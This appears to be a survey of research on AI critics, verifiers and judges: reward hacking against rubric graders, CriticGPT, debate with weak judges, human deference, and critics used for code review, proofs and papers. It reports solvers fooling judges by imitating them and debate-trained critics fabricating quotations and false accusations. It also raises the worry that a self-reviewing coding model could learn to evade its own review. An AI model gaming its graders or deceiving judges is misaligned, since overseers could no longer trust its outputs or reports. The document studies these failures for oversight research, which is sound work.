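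Training a solver against a critic changes the answers the critic sees. If the critic passes some bad answers, training makes similar ones more common, so the critic's accuracy on earlier answers becomes a poor guide to its accuracy on later ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders that checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. A solver trained with the weaker grader reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200, while one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316. Even with the stronger grader, the panel rejected a noticeable share of the criteria that the grader newly counted as met.

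*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which a solver's reward rises while its correctness falls, and reports this pattern in a language model, where a correction to the training reversed it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, by contrast, that training can tolerate many wrong rewards. Both findings could hold if the verifiers make different kinds of errors. Scattered errors add noise, but a solver can learn to exploit errors the verifier makes consistently. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* does not examine which errors cause which outcomes. It also uses a stronger model as its final judge, and acknowledges that agreement with that judge does not prove an answer correct. If the verifier and the judge miss the same error, a solver could learn to make it while its scores from both keep rising.

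## Critics as advisers to a human or model judge

A critique can also go to a judge, a person or model that reads it and decides whether the solution is sound. The judge can reject spurious criticism if it can tell invented errors from real ones. Judges have done well with critics when they could check what they read. Without a way to check, they have often done no better than if they had deferred to a model.

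### Finding flaws in summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model on human-written examples to write short summaries of one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this from the story, which ends with the words "Minecraft Steve".

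The researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, ranked by how helpful the model predicted each would be, and could adopt any of them. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. They edited just 15% of the critiques they adopted. People found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries when they had critiques, compared with 54% when they didn't.

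A longer list of flaws might only mean that people had accepted more bad criticism. To test this, the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and people with the critiques found it 45% of the time. The writers also judged whether each reported flaw was real, and they accepted 73% of those from people working alone and 71% of those from people with critiques. The critiques evidently helped people find more flaws without making them much more gullible. But people with critiques reported more flaws in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary by these figures.

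These judges could read the full text, and the task took them ten minutes at most. The researchers acknowledge that such an easy task leaves little room for help, and that the results might not carry over to work that people find hard to evaluate.

### Flaws a model recognises but does not describe

A judge who relies on critiques learns only about the flaws the critic describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well a model writes summaries, recognises flawed ones, and explains what is wrong with them.

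To measure the model's writing, recognition of flaws and criticism on one scale, the researchers had it write two summaries, then kept one. To measure recognition, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To measure criticism, they had the model criticise both summaries, asked people how serious each criticism was, and kept the summary with the less serious criticism. Picking a summary at random gave the baseline for writing.

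Recognition produced better summaries than criticism did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The researchers conclude that the models had relevant knowledge that they did not express in their critiques. Recognition also did better in a logic task, but criticism did better in addition and reading comprehension tasks. Part of the gap in summarisation may be harmless, because a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is flawed without having noticed any particular flaw.

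### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* applied the same idea to code in 2024. For that paper, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family.

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. Contractors ranked several model-written critiques of the damaged code alongside their own description of the bug.
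3. A reward model learned to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more. To control this trade-off, the researchers added a search when the critic was in use. A CriticGPT critique quotes passages of code and comments on each. The search repeatedly forces the critic to quote another passage, tries four continuations, and keeps the best two. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

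reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ favours thorough critiques, and a smaller one favours critiques with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers could therefore adjust the balance without retraining the critic, though they did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can confirm this at once, since "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir". In the same critique, CriticGPT overstated the seriousness of other issues.

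The researchers tested the critic on bugs that contractors had inserted and on natural errors by ChatGPT. On natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. However, the natural errors all came from ChatGPT's training data, where a person had already caught them, so this comparison doesn't measure how well the critic does on those that people overlook.

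Contractors also edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided contractors. The editing evidently removed some spurious criticism without losing many real bugs. Even so, raters preferred the edited critiques to unaided ones 60% of the time, and they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided ones at least as often.

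CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a second person reviewed the answer with its critique, that person substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when second reviewers had no critiques. This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. It also counts every lowered rating as a success, even if a persuasive but mistaken critique caused it.

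Critiques looked much less useful when researchers measured judges' accuracy directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that were hard to tell from right ones, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each, and it could not spot the bugs. The critic therefore failed where judges most needed help, although this version lacked the search procedure.

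### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic improves the verdicts of a judge model weaker than the solver. They used debate, a proposed oversight method in which models argue in front of a judge. In their version, the solver answers a problem, a critic built from the same model agrees or disagrees, and both argue their case. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the solver defends its answer without a critic.

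The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole answer, so the critic could not help by revealing hidden facts. The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself instead of summarising what it had read. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points, and then the percentage of sampled verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself.

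| Solver and critic / judge | Gain from debate | Checked: answer only | Checked: with solver's defence | Checked: with critic's first message | Checked: full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
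| GPT-OSS-120B / GPT-OSS-20B (code) | 1.4 | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. In the first three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge nearly always checked. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic to read. Both conditions held or failed together across only five pairings, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

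Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Where debate helped, judges who saw only that message agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A developer who wants verdicts, not training data, could therefore skip the rebuttals and save computation.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes a case from each group. One task was to construct a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the solver's program only rejected totals below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic named the correct bound and gave a failing case. The judge then derived the bound itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that no tree of that size could have a total below 5, and rejected the program.

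In the other case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote out a table of checks, but the row for n = 0 relied on a special case that was not in the code, and the judge rejected the valid objection with high confidence. Following a few lines would have confirmed the error, so a specific and correct critique is not enough if the judge only appears to check it.

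A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that macro-F1 can make a random judge look better just because it accepts fewer answers. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, and one that accepts half at random scores 0.50. This effect cannot explain the whole gain from debate, because judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones. But part of the gain depended on the prompt. With a simpler prompt that encouraged less scepticism, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because its score without a critic rose.

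The same reader complained that the set-up was closer to an elaborate grader than to a debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The critic could agree with the solver and had no reason to mislead anyone. In the pairings that benefited, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have got similar labels by using the critic's verdict directly. A judge is mainly useful when the critic might make errors the judge can detect, or might be trying to win.

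### Critics trained to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied critics with an incentive to win. They trained one model to act as both solver and critic on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of eight judgements that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the share that rejected it.

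When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, it learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for right answers.

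This worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs with no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers think this is likely to happen by default when critics train against a judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Instructions to be honest made no difference to what the critic learned. Even when the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, it stopped doing so and began to object to ambiguities in how problems were worded.

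The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. In response, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critique improved the judge's verdicts and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge, although the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

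So rebuttals helped a judge who could not check the critique but added nothing for judges who mostly could. The difference may also come from training, since Elasky and colleagues' critics had not learned to exploit their judges. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their normal judge.

A truthful critic can also fail to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for its own correct verdicts, and it learned to classify solutions accurately. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. If so, a better critic would not have helped much.

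### People who cannot check the answer

Human judges may respond to arguments differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known technologies, one arguing for a true statement and the other for an opposing false one. People chose between the two statements before and after reading one debate. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

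Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy stayed near 50%. The percentages for debate imply a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up with the right answer, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The debates did more to correct mistaken beliefs than to help people find the truth reliably. Among the models that judged the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

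In most real uses, judges know the system's answer and know that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recreated this situation with 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated the probability of each option, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation. The researchers told them that such answers were usually but not always right. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

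GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the research questions got 73% right, and those without got 74%. A person who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have done at least as well as either group.

Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research provided some useful evidence, but not enough to turn them against a wrong answer. Many treated a failure to find contradictions as support. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This is sensible for someone who understands little of what they find and knows that the system is usually right, but it means that they add nothing to the system's judgement.

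Experts thought that 39% of the research questions accompanying GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The experiment shows that pointing laypeople to a topic is of little use if they cannot interpret what they find there. It did not test how people would respond to a critic that named a specific error, because the questions only suggested where to look.

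Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference also explains the result of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a model answered exam questions better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts, participants were most accurate when they did not question the model, and each further message was associated with lower odds of a right answer. Harder questions probably also led to longer chats, which would produce the same pattern. Still, a team can beat both its members without anyone detecting a model error, if the person answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

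### Critiques of critiques

If judging a critique is easier than writing one, a judge who cannot evaluate a solution might still be able to evaluate critiques of it. DeepSeek's meta-verification uses a trained model to evaluate critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether people can do this, and whether the step can be repeated by critiquing the critiques, in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025).

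The researchers gave 32 graduates five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level, people answered a question. At the second, a person read two such answers with their explanations, criticised them, and chose an answer. At the third, the critique of critiques, a person read the two answers and two critiques of them and chose an answer. Because each level takes more work, and the third takes about as much as five separate answers, the researchers also took majority votes over answers or critiques that required the same total effort. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the better of the two votes in the last column.

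| Questions | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote for the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Patterns in figures | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level, and people usually became faster and more confident. But most of the improvement disappears in the comparison with voting. The largest remaining advantage, in maths, is about three questions out of 64, and there is none on Chinese reading. These results are weak evidence that criticising critiques is better than asking more people.

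The researchers then had people judge answers and critiques from Qwen models on maths and English questions that were harder for the people than for the models. Working alone, people answered 44% of the maths questions and 34% of the English questions correctly. After reading the models' work, they were more accurate than the models had been at the previous level in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. Adding critiques of critiques did not reliably help, and in three of four cases people were less accurate with them than with ordinary critiques.

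Wen and colleagues removed all questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. They did this to avoid uniform outputs, but it also removed the cases where every answer and every critique might contain the same mistake.

Model judges can struggle when the answers they compare are wrong. In one test, Qwen2.5-14B read pairs of answers to questions that it often got wrong. It gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was right, and 1.1% when both were wrong. When it judged pairs of critiques instead, the last figure was 1.6%.

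## Critics in use on code, proofs and research papers

In most of the studies so far, researchers knew which solutions were flawed, but people who use critics at work usually don't. Their records cover errors that nobody planted, and they have something to lose if they believe a false criticism or dismiss a true one. But they mostly check what the critic has flagged, and an error that neither the critic nor anyone else noticed is not recorded. The records are therefore better evidence about false alarms than about missed errors.

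### OpenAI's critic for code changes

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a critic that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding model, and runs on every proposed change to its own code. By October 2025, the critic was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

The developers chose precision over recall. They reasoned that engineers will bypass a critic that is slow or often wrong, and then it protects nobody. By their formula, a comment is worth posting if this sum is positive:

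P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm does further harm equal to losing another 10 minutes. A comment about a bug that would later waste two hours is worth posting if it has at least a 19% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 20 minutes, the chance has to be at least 83%. A comment about a typo that would waste five minutes is not worth posting even if it is certainly right.

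Checking a reported error can take much longer than 15 minutes. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalls thinking that a comment was wrong and finding, after an hour's work, that it was right. This happened more than once. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade comments also struggled to tell which ones were correct, because they did not maintain the code.

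Most earlier code critics were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look fine and still break something elsewhere. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole code base and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved the results further. Changing the instructions mostly traded missed bugs for false alarms, as it often did with other prompted critics.

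OpenAI also uses automatic checks to score code while it trains its coding models, but the developers argue against giving engineers the same checks. Oversensitivity is acceptable in a training check, which can also use extra information about what the task requires. A critic for working engineers often has to infer what the author intended, and engineers stop trusting it if it is wrong too often. The developers also worry that a solver trained too heavily to satisfy one critic would start to behave in ways that annoy users, such as being excessively cautious.

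The critic commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of those on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the critic still works on AI-written code. They are watching for a decline because the solver and the critic are the same underlying model, which might learn to write code that gets past its own review. These rates would not necessarily reveal that, because if Codex began to write bugs that the critic could not detect, the critic would not comment on them, and engineers could go on accepting its other comments as often as before.

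In another test, the developers varied how much computation the newer critic could use to look for problems that an earlier critic had found and people had confirmed. Even with little computation, it found many of the serious ones. But as computation was reduced, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, so a team that limits computation for review would lose more protection as AI writes more of its code. The test included only known problems, so it cannot show how many both critics would miss.

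The developers also report, without giving figures, that fewer changes now need bug fixes after they are merged into the shared code. This is the most relevant evidence about missed errors, because it depends on what went wrong later rather than on what the critic flagged.

### What developers do with the comments

A code change after a comment does not prove that the comment was right. An engineer may make a harmless change just to resolve the comment, or pass it to a coding agent, as OpenAI's engineers often do. In revision experiments, solvers sometimes changed right answers just because someone had told them the answers were wrong. An author may also agree with a comment but put off the fix, so leaving the code unchanged does not prove that the comment was wrong.

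Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives 2026 figures for a system in which several agents look for bugs and then try to rule out false alarms. The share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% before it adopted the system to 54% afterwards. The system reports problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those shorter than 50. It once flagged a single changed line that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

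Two independent studies examined public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three AI critics. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI critics with human reviewers in 300 projects. The table shows how much the success rate depends on what counts as success.

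| Source | What counts as success | AI critics | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers did not mark the finding as incorrect | Over 99% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Copilot 73%, Cursor 67%, Codex 55% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | 53% on human-written code, 46% on AI-written code | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related change followed without further discussion between people and AI, and was merged | 25% on human-written code, 31% on AI-written code | 48% on human-written code, 18% on AI-written code |
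| Zhong and colleagues | The author adopted the suggested code, and it was merged | 17% | 57% |

None of these is a measure of precision. Anthropic's engineers may ignore some false alarms without marking them, so the true share of incorrect findings could be well above 1%. On GitHub, people can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything. The last measure can understate precision, because it counts against the critic when a developer fixes a real bug in a different way from the one suggested.

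Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions to find out why they had stayed open. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment. In 112, the developer explained that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. All 470 comments had received a reply, but developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments. The rest could have been right, wrong or unread.

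The gap between AI critics and human reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' study is large, but some of it may be due more to the human reviewers' authority than to their accuracy. An author often needs a colleague's approval to merge a change but can ignore an AI critic without consequences. At least 85% of the conversations that an AI critic started ended with its first comment.

The two studies that separate AI-written from human-written code also had opposite results. Developers at OpenAI acted on comments about AI-written code less often than on comments about human-written code, while developers in the public projects acted on them slightly more often. The figure for public projects comes from only 928 conversations, and in 94% of them the critic was reviewing code written by the same agent.

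### A critic of research proofs

Mathematics offers a better test because experts can judge a proof without relying on how its author responded to criticism. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that they entered in the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 experts refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and at least two graded each proof. The referees passed a proof with a gap only if they would trust a specialist to repair it without checking the repair.

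In ProofCouncil, GPT-5.5 Pro is both solver and critic. The solver writes a proof, the critic reports gaps, and the solver revises. The critic usually has access to earlier drafts and its own comments on them, but the system replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds. If a critic with that history accepts a proof, a fresh one must also accept it before the system treats the problem as solved.

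Six of ProofCouncil's proofs for the ten problems passed. The critic's mistakes on three problems are more informative than the total.

The first problem concerned von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The critic with a memory accepted the proof at seven iterations, and a fresh critic rejected it every time. The referees agreed with the fresh critic, judging that the proof made partial progress but needed major revisions. A critic that has asked for particular repairs may accept the proof once they are made, without reconsidering the rest of the argument. However, this is only one case, since all seven drafts were of the same proof. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a fresh start, because requiring a second acceptance would make the system stricter even if both critics had the same memory.

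On a problem about matroids, a type of combinatorial structure, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof relied on a technical claim that it did not prove and its cited papers did not support. Schmitt and colleagues later showed GPT-5.5 Pro the proof again. The model correctly located the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions only after seeing a human solution, and agreed that the claim was unproved after reading the referees' reports. By then it may have been deferring to the referees, as critics defer to a certified answer.

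This error was typical of the AI proofs in the competition. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the proofs often covered routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the result. Omissions were also the errors that critics missed most often in controlled tests.

The critic made the opposite mistake on a probability problem. At every stage, it rejected a proof that the referees found correct apart from minor revisions. Discarding every proof the critic rejected would have lost one of the six successes.

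ProofCouncil, a system by Schmitt and colleagues, cost about $350 per problem. GPT-5.5 Pro alone cost about $12 per problem and solved four of the nine problems on which ProofCouncil produced an entry. ProofCouncil solved two more, but it could also consult other models and run calculations, so the improvement cannot be attributed to its critic alone.

The researchers also collected open problems from mathematicians, who reviewed 21 attempts and judged five to be complete solutions. None reported that a claimed solution to the stated problem was false, but in two cases the system had solved an easier version of the problem. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the critic is unlikely to catch this because it reads the problem the same way the solver does.

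### Screening answers to Erdős's problems

Misread problems were far more common when Google DeepMind used a critic to screen hundreds of answers in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 problems collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which an online database listed as open. The agent includes a critic that checks arguments written in ordinary language. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

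- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask.
- 13 correctly answered the intended question, though nine of these solutions were already in the literature.

More than two-thirds of the answers that passed were therefore wrong. The critic may still have caught most of the flawed answers. If the other 488 answers were all flawed, it stopped 488 of 625, or 78%. That is an upper limit, because some of the rejected answers, which the team did not have time to grade, may have been right. Correct answers to open problems are also rare, so flawed ones can outnumber them even after good screening. The screening was still useful because it left the mathematicians with 212 answers to read instead of 700.

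Human verdicts were not always certain. One answer to problem 1051 justified an important step by citing standard theorems without details. Four of the five mathematicians who graded it accepted it and one thought it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Feng and colleagues used the answer from a different run in their paper.

### Critics of research papers

Published papers contain many small mistakes, which makes high precision easier to achieve. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a critic based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as incorrect formulas and miscalculated totals, in 2,500 published AI papers. The critic flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. The researchers checked 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%).

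The researchers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially substantive. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 300,000. Most of the others were minor, such as a wrong symbol or a reference to the wrong equation. The researchers were checking their own system, and they sampled only papers in which it had flagged something potentially substantive, so precision may differ elsewhere. Recall was lower than precision. The system caught 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in papers they had co-authored.

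A correct criticism can still be useless to the author. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists therefore judged whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three qualities, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI critics made more incorrect criticisms than those reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

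The instructions probably helped the AI critics, which could make at most five criticisms per paper and supported each with quotations. Human reviewers averaged about nine criticisms and wrote them however they liked. They might also have scored higher if they had been required to choose five points and document them.

Two AI critics raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A panel of AI critics would therefore offer less variety than a panel of people, although about a quarter of the AI critics' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised. Most of the AI critics' incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues.

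Google has also offered a critic directly to authors, described in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). The critic divides a paper into parts, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and combines the resulting reports. Authors could use it before submitting to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, in November 2025 and to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in January 2026. The table gives some of their survey answers.

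| Authors' answers | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 56% | 65% |
| Said it had found a significant gap in the theory | 12% | 35% |

Nearly all the authors wanted to use the tool again, but many did not think its feedback was mostly factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. These answers are compatible, as OpenAI's formula for posting comments suggests. Authors know their own papers well enough to dismiss many false alarms quickly, and finding one fatal error before submission can make up for a lot of wasted checking. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes a STOC author who had for months missed a simple bug that made the whole proof incorrect. An editor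 who knew the paper less well would have more trouble telling a real error like this from the false claims.

Even the satisfaction figures are uncertain. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that 73.3% of 869 respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The later paper by Jayaram and colleagues gives 90.7% of 733. Dropping some responses would not by itself explain the rise, because the second figure implies more satisfied authors (about 665) than the first (about 637). The tool reviewed about 4,500 ICML papers, so both figures omit most users' opinions.

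Jayaram and colleagues separately tested the tool's accuracy on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The tool found 26 of the errors, while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was built on, found 16. This is strong evidence that the extra computation raised recall, at least for errors serious enough that someone had already found them. The result does not show how many false claims the tool also made. The conference authors had also used a version built on an older model.

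### A flaw that more than 80 agents endorsed

False alarms have become a serious burden for people who maintain security software. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, notes that the software project curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In Agarwal's own system, some AI agents look for flaws and others try to refute what they find. These critics rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidate flaws, and the system has found four officially registered vulnerabilities.

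Agarwal did not measure how many real flaws the critics dismissed, but there was at least one. They unanimously dismissed a bug in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the bug more serious, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that would trigger it. The bug is now one of the four registered vulnerabilities.

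In an earlier search of the encryption library OpenSSL, the agents agreed on a flaw that did not exist. By Agarwal's account, all of the more than 80 agents endorsed it, including ten assigned to review it. The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, a weakness in which the software's responses reveal whether decrypted data have a valid format, known as valid padding. An attacker can send altered copies of a message and use the responses to decrypt it a little at a time.

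The agents had assumed that valid padding meant the software had recovered the real key, which is true only of the original message. When an attacker's altered copy happens to have valid padding, it yields a wrong key, which fails the next check just as invalid padding would. A fresh agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing from them.
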